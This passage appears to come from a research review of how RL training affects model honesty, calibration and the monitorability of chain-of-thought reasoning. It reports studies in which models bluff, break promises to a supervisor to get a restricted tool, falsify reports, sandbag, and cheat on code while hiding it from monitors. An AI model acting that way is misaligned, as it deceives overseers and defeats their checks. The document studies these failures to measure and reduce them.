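At a penalty of about 2.9, however, the model still answered 94% of the problems, even though this was above the break-even point. At that penalty, answering raises the expected reward once accuracy passes λ/(1 + λ), or about 75%, and the model's accuracy on the training problems passed this within 40 steps. At the highest penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy and reached only 77% to 80%. The break-even point of 2.34 therefore applies to the starting model, and the penalty that would have caused collapse lies between 2.9 and 9.4.

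Ideally, a model would apply the rule to each question and abstain only when its chance of being right was too low. This model hardly did so. With the penalty at 2.9, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) uses the same break-even rule and proves that a policy with separate parameters for each question does not collapse. A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so learning to abstain on hard ones can spread to easy ones. The same kind of spread made the code models label correct programs as buggy.

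The penalty also sets how sure a model should be before it answers. TruthRL penalises invented answers by 1. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this puts the break-even accuracy at 50%, however hard the questions are.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the developer's chosen penalty for wrong answers. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. So even if a developer sets the penalty to make answering worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, training would push a model that has almost stopped answering to answer more whenever its accuracy is above 50%.

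### Generous, then cut

The race suggests that a developer can train with a low payoff for honesty by starting with a high one. The developer keeps the checker and sets a high payoff, so that the model stays honest while its success rate rises. Once the success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower payoff, the developer makes the cut.

On the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the payoff to a level that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. The success rate had risen to about 0.87 by then, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained at the low payoff from the start had fallen below 50% honesty before recovering.

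On the harder puzzles, the practice phase was the stage with the more generous payoff. The three runs that followed it stayed at least 67% honest throughout, while models trained at the lower payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and only partly recovered.

These tests started from a single generously trained model at each level of difficulty. The researchers didn't try the schedule on code. It would be harder to use there because the generous phase would have to stay below a ratio of about 2.2 to keep the model from learning to call correct programs buggy.

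### What collapsed models still represent

A model might give the wrong verdict because it has stopped distinguishing true statements from false ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activations, to separate derivable from underivable puzzles before reinforcement learning. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

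The probe still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, so the information was still present even though the models now called almost everything derivable. This supports calling the behavior "bluffing", but it doesn't show that the models used the information when they chose their answers.

A developer relying on the probe could still have been misled. The scores for underivable puzzles had moved so far that the probe, at its original cutoff, classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. Finding a new cutoff would require some puzzles with known answers.

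These results all come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps on artificial puzzles, short programs and school mathematics. The code and puzzle models also gave their verdict before the supporting evidence. The theory treats that verdict as a single choice between two options, so it may fit much less well when a model reasons at length before answering. The abstention runs are a partial exception, because their answers came on the final line.

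### Honesty that depends on the grader

In these experiments, honesty scores usually changed when training changed the models' behaviour. But a model can keep the same score while the reason for its honesty changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

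To separate the two, the researchers changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They started with two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. One copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who demand finishing the task at all costs.

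The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get access, the copy had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke this promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
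| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also measured a milder version of the effect at four checkpoints, using choices of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, company leaders or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. On one set of tasks, however, the preference for the grader over users probably weakened.

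The late checkpoint may simply have made better use of the invented documents, since it mentioned them more often in its reasoning. When the researchers kept only responses that recalled the documents correctly, the trend towards the grader remained, but very few of the early checkpoint's responses qualified. They ran this check on the coding-style tests but not the honesty tests, so better recall could account for some of the 78-point difference. The evidence also comes from one training run of one model, and later safety training might have changed the result.

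### Whether a flat score can hide the change

A simple calculation shows how an ordinary honesty test could miss such a change. Suppose a model believes that the grader rewards completion in a fraction q of test cases and honesty in the rest. If the rates in the table apply, the share of broken promises is

early checkpoint: 24% + 16q

late checkpoint: 9% + 78q

where 16 and 78 are percentage points. The two shares are equal when q is about 0.24, at roughly 28%. The honesty score would then be flat over training even though the dependence on the grader had grown nearly fivefold. If q were 0.05, the late checkpoint would look more honest than the early one, with 13% broken promises against 25%. If q rose to 0.9 after deployment, it would break 79% of its promises and the early checkpoint only 38%.

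Even before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion, so the real run did not produce a flat, reassuring score. The experiment shows that the dependence can grow, but not that a good score hid it in practice.

Closer evidence comes from tests that put cues about a grader directly into the prompt or the model's files. In these tests, the early and late checkpoints both mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their reasoning traces and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42% of cases. Only the fine-tuning experiment revealed the large difference between them. One likely reason is that models can recognise cues in a prompt as a test.

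Bottman and Oblomkov's work on bluffing includes a clearer example. They also ran their generous phase on the easier puzzles with the lottery. The resulting model was about as honest as the one trained with the checker, with both scoring close to 100%. After the same cut in payoff, the checker-trained model's honesty never fell below 89%, while the lottery-trained model's fell to 29% before recovering. The earlier honesty scores did not reflect a difference in success rate, 0.87 against 0.76, that mattered as soon as the reward changed.

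A stable score is therefore weak evidence that a property will last under different incentives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Their method may stop working on more capable models, which might notice that their beliefs had been altered and hide how they would otherwise behave.

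## How much of the plateau comes from the measurements

A score may fail to reflect a change in the model, or may change even though the model is as open as before. Most of the evidence for an early rise comes from hint tests, which score only the answers that a hint changed, and training affects which answers those are. Noise and the choice of checkpoints can distort the curves further.

### How the mix of cases moves the score

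*CRoS* (2026) uses a simple hint test, limited to questions that a model answers correctly without help. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint, so a question doesn't count if the model keeps its original answer.

Suppose that when a hint changes a model's answer, the model acknowledges the hint on 70% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and training changes neither rate. As the model becomes more confident about the easy questions, hints change fewer of its answers to them.

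| Checkpoint | Easy answers changed | Hard answers changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| End | 10 | 50 | 45% |

The score falls by 17.5 points even though the model is just as open as before on each kind of question. The same shift can hide an improvement. If both rates rose by 10 points by the middle and another 10 by the end, the score would go from 62.5% to 65% and stay there, so a steady rise would look like a small early gain followed by a plateau.

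The score also depends on the mix of hints. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 answers that 12 open models had changed because of hints. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the reasoning acknowledged 54% of hints that cited someone's opinion and 79% of those that offered improperly obtained information. Suppose a model's changed answers came equally from these two types at first, and it then learned to resist opinions until they accounted for only a quarter. Its score would rise from 67% to 73% even if it acknowledged each type at the same rate as before.

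One check is to count concealed cases as a share of all attempts, including those where the hint failed. In the table, concealed cases fall from 75 to 33, so the lower score can't mean more concealment. The same count rose in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), which tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from a run that rewarded cheating. The test used coding prompts that nudged the model towards a different software library. The model switched libraries in 41% of attempts before the training and 22% after 1,200 steps, while the monitor's detection rate fell from 75% to 25%, so undetected switches rose from about 10 to 16 or 17 per 100 attempts. The loss of easily detected cases can't explain this rise, but chance might, because the samples were small.

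### The sandbagging that disappeared

Late in a large OpenAI training run, g-mean² dropped on a test of sandbagging, which means answering wrongly on purpose. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to noise rather than to the model learning to sandbag in secret. The prompt's effect on the model's answers had fallen towards zero, so there was hardly any sandbagging left to detect.

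They had sampled 30 answers to each problem with the sandbagging prompt and 30 without it, and kept every problem with more wrong answers under the prompt. But when the prompt has no effect, chance alone produces such a difference almost half the time. Suppose a model gives nine wrong answers with the prompt and six without it, by luck. The scoring rule attributes a third of the nine to sandbagging and requires the monitor to flag at least that share. The monitor correctly flags none, so the problem gets a score of zero.

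Such zeros can lower the average. Suppose the model really sandbags on 60 of 100 problems, scoring 0.7 on each, and half of the other 40 pass by luck with a score of zero. The average over those 80 problems is about 0.53. If the model later sandbags on only 10, still scoring 0.7 on each, and half of the other 90 pass by luck, the average over those 55 drops to 0.13. The researchers read samples from before and after the real drop and found that many of the late wrong answers came from problems with little effect, and often weren't the wrong answer the prompt had suggested.

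A stricter threshold for the effect would remove most of the lucky problems but exaggerate the effect in those that remained, since a problem with a small true effect passes only when luck inflates it. The new filter therefore splits the samples at random:

1. It uses 60% of them, 18 with the prompt and 18 without, to decide whether to keep the problem. The difference in error rates must exceed 1.96 times its standard error.
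2. It calculates the score from the remaining 12 and 12, provided that these also show a positive effect.

With 18 samples on each side, a problem would pass with nine wrong answers against three, but not with seven against three. A problem with no true effect has about a 2.5% chance of passing the first step. OpenAI reports a result only if at least 10% of the problems qualify. On the sandbagging test, the share fell below 10% at about step 600, so the corrected curve stops there.

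The apparent decline is gone, but we can't tell from this test whether the model would still have been open if it had sandbagged at step 1,000. The filter also doesn't hold the mix of problems fixed, because different problems can qualify at different checkpoints.

### How noise could create an early rise

Xiong and colleagues also keep any problem with a positive effect, but they use far fewer samples. For most tests they drew four responses with the hint, and their paper gives the number without the hint as eight in one place and four in another. They left out test sets where hints had little average effect, but this doesn't remove problems from the remaining sets that showed a positive effect only by chance.

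Lucky problems could even produce the early rise. Suppose the hint has a real effect on 30 of 100 problems, which score 0.6 each, and none on the other 70. If the model picks the hinted wrong answer to those 70 a quarter of the time anyway, about 34% of them will pass by luck with four responses of each kind. If these lucky problems all score zero, the average across the problems that pass is 0.34. Suppose training then makes the model more accurate, and it picks those wrong answers only 5% of the time. About 15% of the 70 now pass, and the average rises to 0.44 even though the model is no more open. That increase is close to the early gain of 0.11 that Xiong and colleagues found after training on mathematics or programming. The score would then level off because few lucky problems remain.

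This would also explain why checkpoints with lower entropy looked more monitorable, since a model that gives the same answer every time can't produce different answers by chance. But this explanation is only a possibility. Some lucky problems would score above zero, because a model may discuss a hint at length and then reach the hinted answer independently. Drawing more responses and applying the new filter would show how much of the early gain remains.

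### Picking the best of several checkpoints

Xiong and colleagues' comparison of early and late training also has the bias already mentioned. Noise inflates the early peak, which overstates the early gain that ends there and understates the late gain that starts there. The paper doesn't specify whether the late gain ends at the last checkpoint or the best late one.

The table shows the gains one would expect to measure if a score never changed and if it rose steadily. Both cases assume, as before, six early checkpoints with a typical error of 0.04 each, here spaced 50 steps apart.

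| True course | Early gain | Late gain, to the last checkpoint | Late gain, to the best late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Steady rise of 0.02 per 100 steps | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The true gains in the steady case are 0.06 and 0.10. Measuring the late gain up to the last checkpoint makes the rise appear to slow by more than half, from 0.030 to 0.014 per 100 steps, even though it hasn't slowed.

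Over the six kinds of training data, the measured gains average 0.12 early and 0.03 late. If the late gains are measured up to the last checkpoint, correcting them means moving 0.05 from the early gain to the late one, which leaves 0.07 and 0.08. Improvement then slows from about 0.023 to 0.016 per 100 steps, which is hardly a plateau. If the late gains are measured up to the best late checkpoint, they need almost no correction and the slowdown remains large.

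The size of the error is a guess. If 60 problems on one test pass the filter and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the error is about 0.05. Averaging over tests and models helps only if it is done before choosing the peak, because an average of several inflated peaks is still inflated. Xiong and colleagues separately report a late loss of 0.05 for Qwen3-4B after training on mathematics, so they may well have picked a peak for each model.

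Choosing a peak to report can't explain the whole pattern. Most of the plotted curves, which don't depend on that choice, rise quickly at the start and then stall or dip. The gains of 0.17 with instruction-following data and 0.15 with all four kinds of data are also well above the likely bias. But the late loss of 0.04 with mathematics data might not be real.

### Whether different tests agree

If the plateau came only from the way hint tests select answers, a test without that selection should give a different curve. Xiong and colleagues ran one such test, in which they changed the conclusion of the reasoning. It covered five of their test sets, and most of the reasoning drafts came from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. They also checked whether the model gave the same answer when it had to respond immediately and when it could explain further.

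The results broadly agreed with g-mean² for Qwen3-4B, though less consistently for the smaller model. This agreement counts against a pure selection effect, because the draft test doesn't depend on which answers a hint changed. The agreement is weaker evidence about openness, since a model can follow another model's draft faithfully and still omit things from its own. Any two scores that rise early and then stall will also correlate, even if the causes are unrelated.

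Tests that edit the reasoning have problems too, because the edit itself can change the model's decision. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied Qwen3-8B deciding whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Removing half of its reasoning changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of similar length changed 40.3%, mostly towards speaking. Much of the change therefore came from disturbing the format. They use the difference between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points, to measure how much the content of the reasoning matters.

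Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that randomness in a model's answers can largely determine a faithfulness score based on predicting those answers. If a model gives its usual answer only 75% of the time, no predictor can do better than 75%. Across their 15 settings, changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency but only 0.46 with changes in length. On a task about bank customers, Qwen3-4B's consistency rose from about 75% to 84% and its score rose by around 20 points. Ordinary outcome-based training usually makes answers more consistent, so a score like this could rise early and then stall as the answers become nearly deterministic.

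A model can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that reasoning that failed a hint test often passed other tests, in more than half of cases for some models. Larger token budgets also made models mention hints much more often, up to 90% in some settings. A training run that shortens responses could therefore lower the hint-test score partly by leaving less room to mention the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to improve one faithfulness score may not improve others.

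Even within one test, the measured rate depends on the grader. On the same changed answers, Young got an overall rate of 74.4% from a search for set phrases, 82.6% after adding a panel of language models, and 69.7% from Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For opinion hints, the rate was 54% with Sonnet and 97% with the panel, which left almost no room to improve. Whether a curve stalls below its maximum or reaches it can therefore depend on the grader. Xiong and colleagues tried a second monitor, whose scores correlated with the first monitor's at 0.88 to 0.98 on four test sets and at 0.62 on a programming one.

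### Runs that differ only in their seed

Even a perfect test would show only what happened in one run. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO under two rewards, using three random seeds for each. One reward was for correct decisions, and the other included a bonus when completing the reasoning changed the decision. They measured how much the content of the reasoning mattered.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
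|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| With the bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The three runs without the bonus span 0.18, over three times the difference between the averages, and one of them has the opposite sign. Each of the six results was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher with a single run per reward could have reported a large benefit from the bonus or a modest harm, depending on the seeds. If these runs are typical, detecting a difference as small as 0.055 would take roughly 20 runs per reward.

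Almost all of this model's groups were unanimous, which left little training signal, so its results may have varied unusually widely between seeds. But properties that the reward doesn't fix may vary more in general. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Response length varied far more, averaging 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated supervised fine-tuning with only the seed changed, and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest.

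Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their ranking of training data is uncertain, except perhaps for the large gap between science and instruction following. The shape of the curves is more reliable, because early gains exceeded late ones for all six kinds of data, and each comparison is within a single run.

### Which curves hold up

The flat and declining curves are the least exposed to selection bias. Gui and colleagues scored the reasoning steps in all of the model's responses, and the Apple researchers counted consistent reasoning among all responses, so neither result depends on which answers a hint changed. The arithmetic experiment by Jia and colleagues doesn't depend on this either, because they measured directly whether the prompt or the reasoning controlled the answer. Their count of acknowledged hints after mathematics training is more exposed, since it covers only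 responses that followed the hint.

OpenAI's early rise is probably real too, because many of its tests don't add anything to the prompt and so don't need the faulty filter. The late level is less certain, because the true scores were somewhat higher if the average included the false drop in sandbagging. In the small models, some early gain seems real with instruction-following or mixed data, but its size and how sharply it slowed are doubtful.

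A better experiment would test the model on the same questions at every checkpoint and keep the weight of each kind of question fixed. If easy and hard questions had been weighted equally, the score in the first example would have stayed at 55%, and the hidden improvement would have appeared as a rise from 55% to 65% to 75%. The experiment would also report how often the hint changed the answer, since a score based on a handful of changed answers is unreliable.

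Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied models that relied on hints at very different rates. To compare how well monitors did at equal effect sizes, they trained each model to use hints, with three seeds, and saved a checkpoint whenever the hint's effect had grown by a set amount. The same method could compare early and late checkpoints of an outcome-based run, though the extra training might itself change how much the model's chain of thought reveals.

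Researchers should choose which checkpoints to test before they see the results. *MLToolBench* (2026) did this for accuracy by testing only the final checkpoint of each run, and its three outcome-only runs solved 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of familiar tasks. A study of the plateau also needs intermediate checkpoints, at steps fixed in advance. If researchers published the results for every question, step and seed, others could apply a different filter or weighting without retraining the models.

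## Training for the property directly

If side benefits plateau because the reward doesn't depend on them, rewarding them directly should raise the level they reach. For calibration, this largely works. For reasoning, several rewards have made the text more informative, one made no reliable difference, and a penalty that Google accidentally applied to reasoning made a model's shortcuts harder to see. Two other methods raised openness without rewarding it, so the lack of a direct reward can't fully explain the plateau.

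### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues made a small change to the usual reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. A right answer with 100% confidence earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

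If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.40 if the model claims certainty and 0.09 if it states 30%.

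The logarithmic score, another standard choice, lacks the second property. Under it, an answer with an even chance of being right gets at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so a model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score and other suitably bounded scores avoid this problem.

RLCR does not bring back abstention, though. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average. The model therefore learns to give the guess a low confidence instead of withholding it.

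The main experiment used the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. After ordinary training, the model had stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer to these questions. The table also includes a separate classifier trained to predict when the ordinarily trained model was right. AUROC is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on the six | AUROC on the six |
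|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. Both parts of its reward rose smoothly during training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the expected calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone. On unfamiliar datasets the error was still 0.21, which means much of the improvement did not carry over.

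Better confidence scores also don't guarantee good decisions about when to answer. Gui and colleagues applied a confidence cutoff to an RLCR-trained Qwen model on questions that sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. The model responded correctly 61.3% of the time and invented an answer 28.5% of the time. The untrained model, with only a prompt, responded correctly 67.8% of the time and invented an answer 16.2% of the time.

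### Whether to separate confidence from correctness

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so a badly chosen confidence can count against sound reasoning. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 20% gets a reward of 0.36. If most other attempts in the group are correct and confident, this response has a negative advantage, and GRPO makes both its reasoning and its stated confidence less likely.

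Ma and colleagues, who had argued that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions, therefore separated the two signals. Their method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), applies the correctness advantage only to the reasoning and answer, and a confidence advantage only to the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence reward is

−|confidence − target|

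and the target mixes the group's accuracy with the result of the individual attempt:

target = λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × c

If six of eight attempts are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, and including the individual result trains the model to distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones.

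On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 before training to 0.128. The fairer comparisons are with GRPO, at 0.372, and RLCR, at 0.139. DCPO's calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, and its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy, at 60.8% against 56.5%. On programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

RLCR's loss of accuracy depends on the comparison. GRPO scored 60.4% when its confidence was taken from token probabilities, but 57.4% when it had to state a confidence, as the RLCR model did. RLCR's overall score was less than one point below that second figure. The larger loss that Ma and colleagues emphasise, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, amounts to about two of the competition's 30 problems.

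In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with both methods and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their results alongside those of Ma and colleagues, who used five benchmarks. All ECE figures are for stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, five benchmarks | ECE, five benchmarks | Accuracy, eight benchmarks | ECE, eight benchmarks |
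|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 59.3% | 0.344 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 64.2% | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 65.3% | 0.145 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 64.7% | 0.122 |

In the later study, RLCR was slightly more accurate than training on correctness alone, so the case for separating the signals is weaker than Ma and colleagues suggest. The case for rewarding calibration is strong, since both methods that do so more than halved calibration error in both studies.

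The other evidence for separating the signals is that removing the separation from DCPO raised ECE to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%. But RLCR doesn't separate the signals either, and its ECE was 0.139. Part of the damage may come from DCPO's use of absolute error. The proof behind the method doesn't cover absolute error, because it assumes a score that is best when confidence equals the true probability. In the example with six right attempts out of eight, a model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would minimise its average absolute error by always stating 0.875, although the true rate is 0.75.

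### Confidence values that a model rarely states

A model can have a lower ECE without being better able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence for every answer, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that ECE fell but AUROC did not rise during RLCR training of Qwen3-8B.

Their explanation is that the model rarely tries low numbers. Before reinforcement learning, all three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of the confident answers were wrong. Write π for the probability that the model states a particular value, u for that value's expected reward, and J for the average reward over all the values it might state. In a simplified model, the update pushes the value up or down in proportion to

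π(u − J)

Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts at a question but nearly always states 95% confidence. Its average squared error is about 0.36, and stating 60% would reduce this to 0.24. But if it states 60% on only one attempt in a thousand, training pushes it towards that value about 160 times more weakly than if it did so on one attempt in five. More than 99% of groups of eight attempts would include none that state 60%. As with openness, training can hardly reinforce behaviour that the starting model doesn't produce.

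The claim that RLCR fails to improve discrimination needs qualifying, because in the same paper AUROC on the eight mathematics benchmarks averaged 0.824 after RLCR, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.732 after training on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also found higher AUROC with RLCR than with the ordinary reward. The flat training curve and the final averages may come from different questions. Confidence still seems to vary too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

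As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence given in each response with the average of the question's success rate and that response's own result. They used equal numbers of examples for each target confidence, so that the model practised the whole range. The model learned reasoning only from the correct responses, but learned confidence from all of them.

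Adding the supervised stage before RLCR lowered ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On eight benchmarks from other subjects, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. The supervised stage helped all five reinforcement learning methods tested. The same reward therefore leads to different plateaus depending on the starting model, as plain outcome rewards seem to do for openness.

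### Rewards for useful reasoning

Yu and colleagues turned their two measures of reasoning into rewards. Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning, and sufficiency measures whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. They added one or the other to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome + α × sufficiency

reward = outcome + β × causal importance

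They measured causal importance after each tenth of the reasoning instead of after every token to save computation. With both weights at 1, the measure they rewarded rose well above its level under outcome reward alone, and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one measure also generally raised the other.

A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, because the second model would no longer need to see the question separately. Yu and colleagues therefore recalculated the score after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model could also raise its causal importance score without reasoning any better, by settling on its answer later, because the score is higher when the probability of the answer jumps late. Sufficiency also rose, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

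Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks that the model almost never solved. Worked explanations before training had helped more with these tasks, presumably because they taught the model a method, whereas the added rewards can only reinforce the better explanations it already writes.

Gui and colleagues' method, FaithRL, rewards reasoning one step at a time. A verifier checks whether each step is supported, meaning that it uses the evidence needed for the answer. Training reinforces only the supported steps when an attempt has a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported steps when the advantage is negative. When a correct answer follows two supported and two irrelevant steps, training therefore no longer reinforces all four. FaithRL raised the share of supported steps, which stayed flat under ordinary GRPO.

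FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. Let x be the model's rate of correct responses before training and y its rate of invented answers. A correct response then earns y, a needless "I don't know" earns 0 and an invented answer costs x. With x = 0.59 and y = 0.16, answering pays only if the model is right more than about 79% of the time, since

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.16) ≈ 0.79

With both changes, a Qwen model's rate of invented answers fell to 7.3%, from 14.4% under GRPO, and correct responses stayed at about 82%. Adding only the step-level check to GRPO lowered correct responses to 77.8%, so the check seems to reduce accuracy unless it is combined with the new answer reward. Across two mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, the share of supported steps was only 6.5 points higher than under GRPO. The method also needs training data that identifies the relevant evidence, which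 developers have for document questions but seldom for open-ended work.

A bonus that Mendi and Bent tested had much less effect. In their speak-or-stay-silent task, the reward was

c × (1 + 0.3d)

where d is 1 if completing the reasoning changed the decision that the model would have made from a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. Any gain in how much the content of the reasoning mattered was well within the variation between seeds, and the quality of the decisions didn't reliably improve either.

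The bonus may be poorly matched to its purpose. There are only two possible decisions, so if the completed reasoning leads to the right one and the shortened reasoning leads to the other, the shortened reasoning must be wrong. The model therefore gets no bonus for reasoning that points the right way from the beginning. The bonus also can't help when every attempt makes the same wrong decision, because it then multiplies zero. Mendi and Bent varied the attempts more and trained for longer, which they estimate gave five to ten times as much training signal, but performance levelled off at the same point.

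### Reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, released in October 2026, takes a more general approach than choosing a property for a monitor to look for. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that carries as much information as possible about the output that follows. They define this information as the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

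To estimate it, they take several attempts at one prompt and ask how likely each output is after its own reasoning, compared with its average likelihood after all the reasoning in the group. Before an adjustment for length, the reward is

ln(probability given its own reasoning) − ln(average probability over the group's reasoning)

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other three in the group. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero.

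The training concentrates on the least informative attempts, because the average score could otherwise rise just from improving explanations that were already good. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by giving ordinary words private meanings, so that the text predicted the output without helping any reader. The method uses no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor.

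Anwar and colleagues mainly used the method to repair models that other training had made less monitorable. For the GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned to shorten its reasoning, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 23.6% of the lost monitorability. The table shows the results for the programming model that had learned to cheat and hide it. A genuine solution is one that also passes hidden tests.

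| Training | Cheating | Genuine solutions | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 attempts, mostly because the model cheated much less often. Further tests suggested that training moved the model towards reasoning that it already followed with correct code. Without the limit, there was less cheating and the monitor caught a larger share of it, but the monitor also raised many more false alarms and the model solved fewer problems.

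The results for undamaged models are more relevant to the plateau. Anwar and colleagues trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests and tested how well a monitor could predict from part of its reasoning whether the response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about five points on each of the other two. A control that rewarded longer reasoning did not produce these gains.

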